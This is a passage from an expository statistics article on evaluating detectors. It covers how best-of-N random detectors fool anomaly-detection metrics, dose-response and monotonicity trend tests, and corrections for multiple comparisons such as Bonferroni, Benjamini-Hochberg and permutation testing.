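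They also note that the anomalies in the Donut data were much shorter than those in some datasets to which other researchers later applied the method. The Donut researchers also reported how late each alert came, which a single F1 score does not show.

Kim and colleagues suggested a different fix, PA%K, which adjusts a stretch only if the detector flagged more than K per cent of it. With the 500-minute anomaly, a random detector scores at most about 30% when K is 20, and 16% when K is 50.

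### The best of N random detectors

Researchers have proposed many replacements for point-adjusted F1, and most of the evidence that these are robust came from the people who proposed them. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested eleven of them with detectors that have no skill. Each data series had 41 attempts: ten with independent random scores, ten with random walks, ten with a single spike in a random place, ten with regular spikes, and one with the same score at every moment. The main test used 250 series from the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with one anomaly. The typical anomaly lasted 101 time steps and made up 0.34% of its series.

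Lyu counted a metric as fooled on a series if the best of N attempts reached at least 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors. Several of the metrics need a short explanation. Affiliation-F1 measures how close in time the alerts are to the anomalies. AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Range-AUROC is AUROC with a margin of tolerance around each anomaly, and VUS-ROC and VUS-PR average AUROC and AUC-PR over many such margins. Range-based F1 gives credit for the part of each stretch that the alerts cover. The table shows the share of series on which each metric was fooled:

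| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 | Attempts needed to fool it on a quarter of the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% | 3 |
| Range-AUROC | 5% | 27% | 64% | 9 |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 11 |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 11 |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% | more than 41 |
| AUC-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% | more than 41 |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% | more than 41 |
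| PA%K, K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% | more than 41 |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% | more than 41 |

With a single attempt, none of the metrics is easy to fool. With three, affiliation-F1 fails on a quarter of the series, and with about ten, the AUROC group does too. At 41 attempts, affiliation-F1 is worse than point-adjusted F1, the metric it was meant to improve on. Random detectors fooled point-adjusted F1 on about 76% of the series.

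AUROC is vulnerable to picking the best of many attempts because each series has only one anomaly. A random walk drifts slowly, so it stays at about the same height throughout a short anomaly, and the anomaly's points tend to rank high or low together. If a walk's AUROC were equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of ten walks would average 0.91. In Lyu's data, the best of all 41 attempts had a median AUROC of 0.90.

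Even such a lucky walk has low precision. In a series of 30,000 time steps, a score that ranks the anomaly above 90% of the normal moments has an AUROC of 0.90. But flagging the 101 anomalous steps then means flagging about 2,990 normal ones too, for a precision of 3%. The median AUC-PR of the best attempt was 0.03, compared with 0.51 for the best real detectors. Affiliation-F1 fails because it tolerates alerts that miss the anomaly by up to four times the anomaly's length, so a typical random detector scores 0.68 before any selection.

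These results depend partly on the benchmark. On data from server machines, the real detectors did so well that even the best of 41 random attempts rarely came close. On the Numenta benchmark, where about 10% of the moments are anomalous, the best of 41 random attempts matched the real detectors on 25% of the series under VUS-PR and 35% under range-based F1. The server and Numenta sets have only 28 and 52 series, respectively. Lyu's six real detectors are mostly older methods, but stronger detectors would not have fixed the problem for affiliation-F1 or AUROC, because the real detectors already scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the series where random attempts matched them.

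Lyu also argues that a partly skilled detector would gain at least as much from repeated attempts as a random one. That does not follow for a detector that already scores 0.97, because it has almost no room to improve. The random detectors are better understood as a test of the metric. Few researchers would publish a random detector, but many run a detector with several seeds. On a series with a single anomaly, AUROC varies a lot by chance between seeds, so they can pick a high score that owes much to luck.

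The stress test also shows that the choice of metric matters among real detectors. The metrics ranked the six in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 means identical order. But on 84% of the series, the replacement metrics did not all put the same detector first. Six detectors are too few to give a precise figure, but a researcher who wants a particular detector to win will often find a metric on which it does.

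### Measures without a threshold

AUROC and AUC-PR don't require choosing a threshold. If the researchers with the two detectors had settled on AUROC in advance, they would have had one gain to report instead of 40. AUROC's weakness in the stress test wouldn't affect them much, because their test has 600 wrong answers and 400 right ones, so neither kind is rare. For rare anomalies, AUC-PR held up far better than AUROC under repeated attempts.

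The area under a curve still depends on thresholds because it summarizes performance over all of them. Sørbø and Ruocco warn that it may give too much weight to thresholds nobody would use. A detector with a larger area can be worse at the threshold the operator needs.

AUC-PR also ignores how close an alert is to an anomaly in time. An alert one minute before the labelled start counts as a false alarm, although the experts may have disagreed about when the anomaly began. Tolerance margins solve this but again give detectors some unearned credit. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, found that a random detector's average VUS-PR rose from 0.03 with no margin to 0.16 with margins of up to 128 time steps.

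Two metrics rank the detectors LOF and SAND differently on a series with three anomalies. LOF's scores stay flat except near the anomalies, while SAND's vary over the whole series and include a false alarm. AUC-PR ranks SAND first, by 0.225 to 0.198, but a new measure, AutoVUS, ranks LOF first, by 0.605 to 0.261. For each anomaly and detector, AutoVUS picks the margin with the largest gain over a random baseline. Subtracting the baseline keeps a random detector's average at 0.04 with margins of up to 128 steps. But AutoVUS is also a maximum over many margins, so it would be worth running Lyu's best-of-N test on it.

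Researchers can now choose from more than twenty metrics, according to *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Zhong and colleagues advise against point-adjusted F1, find that no single metric is enough, and recommend reporting several. Reporting several helps readers only if researchers report every metric they computed. Simmons and colleagues proposed that psychologists list every outcome they measured and begin the list with the word "only", and the same rule would work here.

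## Whether the gain changes consistently across settings

Unlike metrics, thresholds have an order, so a real gain at one threshold should usually appear at neighbouring ones too. A detector that is truly better at 0.70 should usually be better at 0.65 and 0.75, because a small change in the threshold changes only a small share of the decisions. A high result between two low ones looks more like luck. The same reasoning applies to any graded setting, such as the dose of a drug or the size of a model. The check works well when each setting has its own test data. When every threshold is applied to the same set of answers, neighbouring thresholds share most of their random error, so noise alone can produce a smooth curve.

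### Two rows with the same peak

Suppose the researchers had collected a fresh set of 1,000 answers for each of the ten thresholds. The errors in the ten accuracy gains would then be independent, with a standard error of 1.0 point each. Here are two rows of gains, in percentage points, that they might have found:

| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
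|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | −0.4 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.3 | 2.1 | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Row B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Both rows peak at 2.1 points, so a paper that gave only the highest cell would report the same gain for either. In row A, the cells next to the peak are 0.3 and −0.6. Nobody picked these two for being high, so the winner's curse doesn't inflate them (if anything, they are slightly too low, since they had to be below the peak). Their average is −0.15, which is not evidence of a gain near 0.70.

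Two simple calculations use the whole row. The first is the average gain, which is 0.18 points for A and 1.22 for B. Each average combines ten gains with independent errors and a standard error of 1.0 point each, so its own standard error is 1/√10 = 0.32 points. The averages are therefore 0.6 and 3.9 standard errors above zero. This distance in standard errors is called z.

The second is a linear trend. The analyst weights each gain by its place in the row, in steps of 1 from −4.5 for the first threshold to 4.5 for the last, and adds up the weighted gains. The weights sum to zero, so a gain that is the same at every threshold contributes nothing. The sum is 1.5 for row A and 17.9 for row B. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, √82.5 = 9.1, so z is 0.2 for A and 2.0 for B.

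The average gain shows whether the newer detector is ahead, and the trend shows whether its lead changes with the threshold. A detector that led by 1.2 points at all ten thresholds would have a trend of zero and still be clearly better, so a zero trend is not evidence against an advantage.

The spread of row A's gains also looks like pure noise. The ten gains have a standard deviation of 0.97 points, about what errors of 1.0 point would produce if the true gain were the same everywhere. The estimated spread of the true gains is then zero, so shrinkage would pull the 2.1-point gain down to the row's average of 0.18.

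### One test instead of ten

Suppose the newer detector's true gain is 1.0 point at every threshold. A test at a single threshold would find a significant gain about 17% of the time. Ten separate tests, corrected to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, would find at least one significant gain about 30% of the time. A single test of the average gain would detect it 89% of the time, because it combines all ten results. A trend test has a similar advantage because it uses the order of the settings.

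Most trend tests come from medicine and toxicology, where the settings are doses. The Cochran–Armitage test, for results that are either yes or no, is the most widely used. It measures the slope of a straight line through the proportions:

z = Σ yᵢ(Dᵢ − D̄) / √( p̄(1 − p̄) × Σ nᵢ(Dᵢ − D̄)² )

Here yᵢ is the number of positive cases among the nᵢ in group i, Dᵢ is that group's dose, D̄ is the average dose over all cases, and p̄ is the overall proportion of positive cases. *A modified Armitage test for more than a linear trend on proportions* (Hothorn and Schaarschmidt, 2020) uses data on papillomas, a kind of benign tumour, in mice that drank water containing acrylamide. The last column below compares each group separately with the mice that got no acrylamide.

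| Dose (millimolar) | Mice with papillomas | Mice | Share | z against the undosed mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 46 | 0% | |
| 0.0875 | 2 | 45 | 4.4% | 1.4 |
| 0.175 | 2 | 46 | 4.3% | 1.4 |
| 0.35 | 6 | 47 | 12.8% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 6 | 44 | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The trend test gives z = 2.67/0.94 = 2.8, which is higher than the z for any of the four separate comparisons. Because it is a single test, it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. These z values are rough because there were only 16 papillomas.

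Many real effects don't follow a straight line. In a trial of a cream against a fungal infection, the cure rate was 36% with no active ingredient and 79%, 69% and 65% at strengths of 1%, 2% and 4%. The cream clearly had an effect, but the cure rate jumped at the first dose and then levelled off or fell slightly. The slope of a straight line fitted against dose has a z of only 1.7, and Hothorn and Schaarschmidt report a p-value of 0.14 for it after adjusting for the other models they tried.

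The Williams test works even when the response levels off at higher doses. It compares the undosed group with the highest dose, then with the two highest doses pooled, then with the three highest, and so on, and takes the largest of these test statistics. The critical value accounts for the overlap between the comparisons. In the cream trial, the p-value was 0.044 for the highest strength alone, 0.0013 for the two highest pooled, and less than 0.001 for all three.

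The Tukey trend test also fits a straight line, but does so three times, against the dose, the rank of the dose and the logarithm of the dose. It too takes the largest result and corrects for having tried three. The Jonckheere test uses only the order of the measurements, counting how often one in a later group exceeds one in an earlier group. Ten single gains form 45 pairs. The later gain is higher in 23 of them in row A, close to the 22.5 expected by chance, and in all 45 in row B.

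Hothorn (2020), in *Claiming trend in toxicological and pharmacological dose-response studies*, objects to the wide use of the Cochran–Armitage and Jonckheere tests because both lose power when the effect levels off, and because researchers rarely know the shape in advance. He recommends running the Tukey and Williams tests as one joint test. The models are strongly correlated, so the correction for trying several is small. Hothorn and Schaarschmidt took the best of nine models of the acrylamide data (three dose scales combined with three ways of expressing the effect) and got a p-value of 0.0013 after correcting for all nine. The p-value would have been 0.0007 if they had chosen only the best way of expressing the effect beforehand.

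### Smokers, stocks and every single step

Epidemiologists have long used graded effects as evidence. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, listed nine things to consider before concluding that one thing causes another, and the fifth was a biological gradient. His example was British doctors, whose yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 in non-smokers, 0.57 in those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 at 15 to 24, and 2.27 at 25 or more. Hill thought this steady rise added a great deal to the simpler fact that smokers die of lung cancer more often. If light smokers had died more often than heavy ones, the case would have been weaker, though not necessarily lost, because it would have needed a more complicated explanation. But he did not make any of the nine a requirement.

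The gradient was persuasive partly because the effect was so large. Heavy smokers had 32 times the death rate of non-smokers, and each group differed from the next by far more than chance could explain. A gradient in gains of one or two points is less persuasive, because chance could more easily explain the differences between settings.

Economists have studied how hard it is to establish that something rises at every step. In standard asset-pricing theory, stocks that move more strongly with the market (those with a higher "beta") should earn higher average returns. The usual test sorts stocks into ten groups by beta and compares the top group with the bottom one, ignoring the eight in between. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Monotonicity in asset returns*, proposed a test that uses all ten. They calculate the difference in return between each group and the next, take the smallest of the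 nine differences, and use the bootstrap to work out how large the smallest difference would be if all the groups had the same true return.

| What the groups are sorted by | Top minus bottom, % per month | z, top against bottom | p-value for a rise at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks by beta, 1963–2001 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.039 |
| Treasury bills by time to maturity, 1964–2001 | 0.05 | 2.42 | 0.95 |
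| Stocks by their return over the past year, 1963–2006 | 1.47 | 5.67 | 0.29 |

The two tests disagree in all three cases. Bills with eleven months to run had clearly higher returns, measured as the extra over a one-month bill, than bills with two, but returns dropped between nine and ten months. When stocks were grouped by their return over the past year, the top group went on to earn far more than the bottom group, but the fifth group earned less than the fourth. Grouping stocks the same way with data going back to the 1920s gave a p-value of 0.002, so the earlier failure may only have reflected noise.

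For beta, the test found a significant rise at every step even though the average return fell at five of the nine steps between the ten groups. The falls were small compared with those that noise would typically cause if all ten true returns were equal, which counts as evidence for a rise in this test.

Romano and Wolf (2013), in *Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns*, explain why this is a mistake. The test assumes that the true returns either rise at every step or never rise, which leaves out patterns such as a row that rises at nine steps and is flat at one. In their simulations with ten steps, one of them flat, the test wrongly found a rise at every step in up to about 70% of cases, against the intended 5%. Their safest alternative requires each step to be significant by itself, so even the smallest must be at least about 1.645 standard errors above zero. Ten groups of stocks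 whose returns fall at five steps can't pass it.

Row B can't pass it either. Its steps are between 0.1 and 0.3 points, and with independent errors each step has a standard error of 1.4 points. For a step of 0.2 points to reach 1.645 standard errors, the researchers would need about 135,000 answers at each threshold instead of 1,000. So a row like B doesn't justify writing that the gain "rises at every threshold", even when every printed number is higher than the last. Someone choosing between two detectors only needs a positive average gain over the thresholds that matter.

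### Smooth curves made of noise

Row B still looks convincing because noise seems unlikely to produce ten gains in perfect order. If the errors were independent and the true gains equal, the chance would be 1 in 3,628,800, because all 10! orders would be equally likely and only one rises throughout.

In a sweep over the same 1,000 answers, the noise moves like a random walk, as the discussion of neighbouring thresholds showed. The chance that all nine steps go up is then 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512, which is about 7,000 times higher than with independent errors. If a rise in at least seven of the nine steps is enough to impress a reader, a random walk will produce one 9% of the time and independent noise 1.3% of the time. A steady fall might impress the reader equally, and counting falls as well doubles these probabilities.

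The Jonckheere test shows how badly this can mislead. All 45 pairs in row B are in order, which gives a z of 4.0 and an exact p-value of 1 in 3.6 million. But the test doesn't use the standard error of the gains, and it assumes the ten results are independent, which they aren't in a sweep.

The row itself contradicts that assumption. All ten gains in row B lie within 0.1 points of a straight line. Independent errors of 1.0 point would scatter them by about a point around it, and the chance of such a close fit would be less than one in 100 million. Either the errors are much smaller than 1.0 point or the ten gains share nearly all of their error. (Row A has the opposite problem. Its gains jump by about 1.6 points from one threshold to the next, where a sweep over one set of answers would typically move by 0.8. It could come from ten separate test sets but hardly from one.)

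The amount of evidence in row B therefore depends on how the errors correlate. The table uses the same ten gains and the same standard error of 1.0 point throughout.

| Errors in the ten gains | z for the average gain | z for the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Correlation of 0.7 between neighbours, 0.49 two steps apart, 0.34 three apart, and so on | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Correlation of 0.9 between every pair | 1.3 | 6.2 |

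The middle line uses the correlation estimated earlier for the two detectors at neighbouring thresholds, and neither z value there reaches the usual cutoff of 1.96. In the last line, the ten thresholds provide little more information than one would. The average gain of 1.22 points has a standard error of 0.95, almost as large as that of a single cell, so z falls to 1.3.

The z of 3.9 came from having 10,000 answers in all. If the researchers had only 1,000 and used a separate 100 for each threshold, the errors would again be independent, but each gain would have a standard error of 3.2 points. The average of the ten gains would have a standard error of 1.0 points and a z of 1.2, because spreading 1,000 answers over more thresholds doesn't add information.

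### Errors that move the whole row

The trend's z of 6.2 in the last line of the table is compatible with the weak average. When every pair of errors correlates at 0.9, nearly all the error is shared, so it raises or lowers all ten gains together. This shared error affects the average but not the trend, which depends only on how the gains differ from one another. Row B would then be strong evidence that the newer detector does relatively better at strict thresholds, but weak evidence that it is better overall. If the shared error were +1.5 points, the true gains would range from −1.3 to +0.6, and the newer detector would be behind at six thresholds, level at one and ahead at three, with the same trend in row B.

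Errors like this usually come from the baseline. Suppose a team trains the older detector once and the newer one ten times, raising a setting each time, and subtracts the same baseline score from all ten results. If every training run is equally noisy, any two of the gains correlate at 0.5, because half of the variance in each gain comes from the shared baseline run. The z for the average of row B would then be 1.6. Thomas had this problem without any ordered setting, in language-model experiments that compared six changes with a single unlucky baseline run.

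Toxicologists see such shifts when several laboratories repeat the same experiment. In the Ames test, technicians expose bacteria to increasing amounts of a chemical and count the mutants. *Similarity of multiple dose-response curves in interlaboratory studies in regulatory toxicology* (Hothorn and Spiliotopoulos, 2022) compared results for one substance from seven laboratories. The curves all rose and had similar shapes, but some laboratories had higher counts than others at every concentration, including zero. One of them had used bacteria from a different supplier, with a higher natural mutation rate. Each laboratory compares its dosed bacteria with its own undosed ones, so the shift doesn't affect the comparison. If one laboratory had used another's undosed counts instead, it would have found a false effect at every dose.

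Whatever the data, recall can't rise as the threshold rises, because a detector can only drop flags. The answers it flags at 0.75 are a subset of those it flags at 0.70. Random scores would also produce a steady decline in recall from 0.50 to 0.95, so that decline isn't evidence that a detector is well behaved. The *gain* in recall can move either way, because it is the difference between two recalls that each fall or stay the same.

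A third factor that changes along with the setting can also cause a real trend. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* describes how the rate of tuberculosis might rise steadily with alcohol consumption because people who drink more also live in more crowded conditions. No trend test can detect this, because the trend is real. Researchers can be misled in the same way, for instance if they train each larger version of a model on more data and credit the whole improvement to size.

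### Real gains that peak in the middle

An isolated peak is often noise, but a real effect may also produce a gain that rises and then falls across thresholds. The two detectors make identical decisions at both ends of the threshold scale, so the accuracy gain is zero there, and any real advantage of the newer detector must appear in between. The gain in Row B is still rising at 0.95, but it would have to fall as the threshold rose further. Requiring a steady rise would therefore mean rejecting any detector tested over the full range of thresholds.

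Medicine has similar cases. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* mentions risks that follow a J-shaped curve and treatments, such as inhaled steroids in asthma, that presumably work but show no gradient. An allergen may do nothing below a certain dose and trigger a full reaction above it, so a study whose doses are all above or all below that dose will show no gradient.

The best-developed methods come from toxicology, where effects often weaken at the highest doses. Hothorn's example is a 13-week study of a chromium compound's effect on urea nitrogen in rats' blood, a sign of kidney trouble. Urea nitrogen rose with dose up to 500 and dropped back at 1,000. A straight-line fit across all doses gave a test statistic of −0.3, and the highest dose alone differed from no dose by 0.2 standard errors. The Williams comparison that pooled the two highest doses gave a test statistic of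 6.5, with an average increase of 2.8 milligrams per decilitre.

What a toxicologist does about the downturn depends on the question:

- When "trend" has to mean a steady rise, the toxicologist asks for two significant results, one from a trend test and one from a comparison of the highest dose with no dose. The rats' results fail the second. Hothorn remarks that the second comparison can even serve alone.
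- In tests for mutations in cell cultures, toxicologists still want to detect the rise. High doses may simply poison the cells, which leaves fewer to mutate. The informal practice is to run the trend test up to the dose with the visible peak and ignore the rest, but this lets the data choose where the test stops. The correct version runs the test for every possible stopping dose, takes the largest result, and compares it with how large the largest would be by chance.

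The second method suits the two detectors well. The researchers would test for a rise up to each possible peak and use the correlations between thresholds to set a critical value that accounts for the choice of peak.

An ordinary trend test can make a more worrying error when the true curve has a hump. *Safe hypotheses testing with application to order restricted inference* (Davidov, 2026) shows that the test can reject "no difference" and report a steady rise that does not exist. Suppose three thresholds have true gains of 0, 2 and 1 points. Because the first gain is lower than both the second gain and the average of the other two, the probability that a common trend test reports a steady rise approaches 1 as the data grow. Statisticians call this a Type III error, because neither of the two hypotheses under test is true.

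Davidov's remedy adds a preliminary test of whether the data fit the assumed order. If the data fit and the trend test is significant, the researchers may report a rise. If the trend test is significant but the data don't fit, they have probably made a Type III error and should reconsider the assumed shape. The method removes the error only as samples become large, so with 1,000 answers it could still miss a modest hump.

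### Choosing the range after seeing the curve

In row A, the gain rises from −1.1 to 0.3 to 2.1 points at thresholds of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. Three neighbours in rising order appear somewhere in 77% of rows of ten independent noise results. A team could therefore usually find such a rise in pure noise, show only those three thresholds, and say that the gain grows as the detector becomes stricter.

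A trend across a longer range is less likely to appear by chance, but there are still many ranges to choose from. A row of ten thresholds contains 21 ranges of at least five neighbours. Each can show a rise or a fall, which makes 42 possible trends for one metric. Because the ranges overlap heavily, these amount to far fewer than 42 independent tests, but picking the best one still overstates the slope for the same reason that picking the best cell overstates the gain.

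A team can find a sensible explanation for a trend in either direction after seeing it. If the gain grows with the threshold, they could say the newer detector is better at ranking the most doubtful answers. If it shrinks, they could say the detector is better at catching subtle errors. A test for a rise alone has a 5% false-positive rate when z must exceed 1.645. If the team instead chooses the direction after looking at the curve, the rate is 10% with the same cutoff.

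Trend tests assume that researchers choose which trend to test before looking at the data. Hothorn and Schaarschmidt consider only one-sided tests because, they argue, researchers who look for a trend almost always know which direction to expect. Romano and Wolf state that the characteristic used to order the groups must be fixed in advance and must not depend on the data.

### Moving the threshold a little

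Many papers include a sensitivity analysis, in which the researchers change the threshold slightly and report that the result stays about the same. This tests whether the conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice of 0.70 over 0.71. It is easily confused with evidence of a consistent trend, but it doesn't show whether the gain would hold on new data.

Suppose the two detectors are equally good and the gain of 2.1 points at 0.70 is entirely luck. With a correlation of 0.7 between the gains at neighbouring thresholds, the expected gain at 0.75 on the same answers is 0.7 × 2.1 = 1.5 points. If the threshold moves by only 0.01, about 12 answers can change the gain instead of 60, so the correlation rises to 0.94 and the expected gain to 2.0 points. A false gain will therefore pass almost any sensitivity analysis on the answers that produced it. On fresh answers, the expected gain is zero at all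 three thresholds.

Some detectors have so few possible scores that nearby thresholds give identical results. Suppose a detector asks for a yes or no on whether each of five extra answers contradicts the first, and uses the share of yeses as its score. The score can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Thresholds of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 therefore flag the same answers, which makes the detector's performance look stable over that range.

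Sensitivity analysis is still useful for finding fragile results, although passing it adds little evidence that a gain is real. A gain that disappears when the threshold moves by 0.01 depends on a handful of answers, and a detector's scores will rarely stay that steady in practice.

### Trends that come back

A trend is persuasive when the researchers predicted its direction before they saw the results, show every setting they tried, and find it again in data with different errors. The last condition is the strongest check against a random walk, because any random walk in a second, independent set of answers will be unrelated to the first.

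Researchers can test this without estimating any correlations within a sweep by running both detectors on several separate sets of answers and reducing each sweep to one number, its slope. The slopes are independent even though the gains within a sweep are not. Suppose five sets of 1,000 answers give slopes of 0.35, 0.08, 0.41, 0.04 and 0.22 points per threshold. Their average is 0.22 and their standard deviation is 0.16, so the standard error of the average is 0.07 and the average lies 3.0 standard errors above zero. With five sets the cut-off is 2.78, not 1.96, because the standard deviation is estimated from only five slopes. The trend is significant, though two of the five slopes are close to zero. The same calculation works for the average gain of each sweep, which matters more for choosing a detector.

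If separate sets are out of reach, different benchmarks can do a similar job. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* trained detectors of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how well they mark the wrong passages in answers to mathematics questions. The paper states that performance "scales consistently with model size". These are the F1 scores, in per cent:

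| Detector size (billion parameters) | Math-500 | AIME-2024 | AIME-2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63.6 | 61.4 | 64.3 | 65.0 |
| 1.7 | 64.4 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 65.6 |
| 4 | 64.6 | 63.7 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| 8 | 64.6 | 63.6 | 68.9 | 68.5 |

The largest detector beats the smallest on all four benchmarks, by 0.9 to 4.5 points, and the average over the benchmarks rises with each size. But the scores rise at every step on only two of the four. On the other two, doubling the size from 4 to 8 billion parameters lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. The claim is reasonable about the direction but overstates how consistent the gain is. Before this training, the same models' scores increased much more with size. Their F1 on Math-500 rose from 9.9 to 24.0, 42.2 and then 49.5, and it rose at every step on the other three benchmarks too.

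All four columns test the same four trained detectors. If the 1.7-billion-parameter detector had an unlucky training run, its scores would be lower on every benchmark, and the agreement between columns would not reveal it. Checking for this requires retraining the detectors with new seeds. Testing on several benchmarks reduces the effect of luck in the questions, which new seeds do not.

Hill made the same distinction when he wrote about consistency. He described a study that asked patients admitted for a perforated ulcer or a hernia about recent troubles at home. Someone whose wife has just left will still go to hospital at once with a perforated ulcer, but may put off a hernia operation, so the ulcer patients will seem to have more troubles. Repeating the study exactly would give the same wrong answer every time. Hill gave more weight to similar results reached in quite different ways.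 He cited 29 studies that had looked back at the habits of lung cancer patients and 7 that had followed smokers and non-smokers forward, all of which found a link between smoking and lung cancer. For the two detectors, the equivalent would be to test them on another language model's answers, with people checking those answers instead of whatever program marked the first thousand.

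## Adjusting for the number of settings tried

An ordinary significance test compares a gain with what luck would produce at a single setting. Because the researchers took the best of 40 settings, a fair test compares their 2.1-point gain with what luck would produce in the best of 40. Several standard corrections do this without new data.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 cells, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125, which requires a z of about 3.2 instead of 1.96. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never larger than the sum of their separate chances. If each of the 40 tests has a 0.125% chance of a false positive, the family-wise error rate (the chance of at least one false positive) is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

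On 1,000 answers, where the standard error is 1.0 point, the best cell would need a gain of 3.2 points to pass. A measured gain of 2.1 points would need about 2,400 answers to just pass. If the true gain were 2.1 points, the researchers would need about 3,800 answers for an 80% chance of passing, compared with 1,800 for a single test planned in advance.

Holm's method is less strict but also keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%. Researchers sort the K p-values from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with 0.05 / K, the next with 0.05 / (K − 1), and so on, and stop at the first one that fails. Every result before that point is significant. This doesn't help the two detectors, because the smallest p-value still has to be below 0.00125. It helps researchers with several strong results, as in this invented group of five tests:

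| p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 4 |

### The false discovery rate

The Benjamini–Hochberg method in the last column instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the results declared significant. Researchers compare the j-th smallest of K p-values with 0.05 × j / K, find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, and declare it and all smaller ones significant.

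Controlling the false discovery rate suits researchers who publish many findings and can accept a few false ones. André and colleagues applied a false-discovery correction across all 378 tests in their study of confidence intervals. The method suits the paper on the two detectors less well, because that paper makes only one claim. If no cell has a true gain, every significant result is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The method then has to be as strict, on average, as one that controls the family-wise error rate.

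The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any correlation, but it divides each cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 4.3 for 40 cells. This lowers the cutoff for the smallest p-value from 0.00125 to about 0.0003. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, simulated equally good search engines and found it striking that this variant produced fewer false positives than Bonferroni or Holm. This happens because, when there are no real differences, usually only the smallest p-value has a chance of passing, and this variant gives it a lower cutoff than Bonferroni or Holm does.

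### Shuffling the whole search

The Bonferroni cutoff depends only on the number of tests, so it is the same whether the 40 gains are unrelated or almost identical. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, criticises its routine use for comparisons that share test items and are therefore strongly dependent. A permutation test of the whole search takes the dependence into account:

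1. For each of the 1,000 answers, the researchers toss a coin. On heads, they swap the two detectors' decisions on that answer at all ten thresholds together.
2. They recompute all 40 gains from the swapped decisions and divide each by its standard error to get a z.
3. They keep only the largest of the 40 z values.
4. They repeat this 10,000 times. The share of shuffles in which the largest z is at least 2.1 is the corrected p-value.

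After the swaps, the labels "newer" and "older" are arbitrary, so the best result from each shuffled search is due to chance. The shuffles preserve the correlations between the 40 cells because each answer's ten decisions stay together and all four metrics are still computed from the same decisions. If all 40 cells always had the same z, the largest would equal the others, and the cutoff would be the same as for a single test.

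With the correlations estimated earlier for neighbouring thresholds and for the four metrics, the largest z would reach 2.1 in roughly 2,300 of the 10,000 shuffles, giving a corrected p-value of about 0.23. The p-value would be 0.51 if the 40 cells were independent and 0.71 with a Bonferroni correction (40 × 0.0179). All three p-values are one-sided, counting only gains for the newer detector. Even at the lowest of these, nearly one search in four would find a z this large between two equally good detectors. Allowing for correlation only slightly lowers the z needed for significance at the 5% level, from 3.0 under a one-sided Bonferroni correction to about 2.8.

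The researchers keep the largest z rather than the largest gain because the noisiest cells, such as precision at 0.95, would otherwise dominate the comparison. Dividing by the standard error mostly fixes this problem, but *gammaMAXT*, a paper on genetic tests, notes that the correction can still be uneven if the statistics' distributions have different shapes. Researchers can then convert every cell to a p-value and keep the smallest, which takes more computing.

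Medical and biological researchers use the same idea to correct for trying several models. In *Functional Coupling and Longitudinal Outcome Prediction in First-Episode Psychosis*, the team ran 16 versions of one prediction method. They shuffled the outcomes among the patients 1,000 times, and after each shuffle they reran all 16 versions and kept the highest score. *Uncovering actionable trade-offs of antifungal resistance in a yeast pathogen* did this for 58 combinations of model and input selection, but with only 100 shuffles. The p-value then moves in steps of 0.01 and is exactly zero if no shuffle does as well as the real result. Counting the real result as one of the shuffles avoids this by making the smallest possible p-value 1/101.

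The test has two requirements. First, under the hypothesis of no difference, it must not matter which detector produced which decision, as *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (2022) explains. This is stricter than equal accuracy. Second, the answers must not come in related groups, because the test swaps each one independently. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, has variants of the same task, so its researchers swap whole families of tasks together. With 14 families there are only 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations of swaps, and the researchers tried them all. For one pair of models, 24 of these gave a difference at least as large as the observed one, a p-value of 0.0015.

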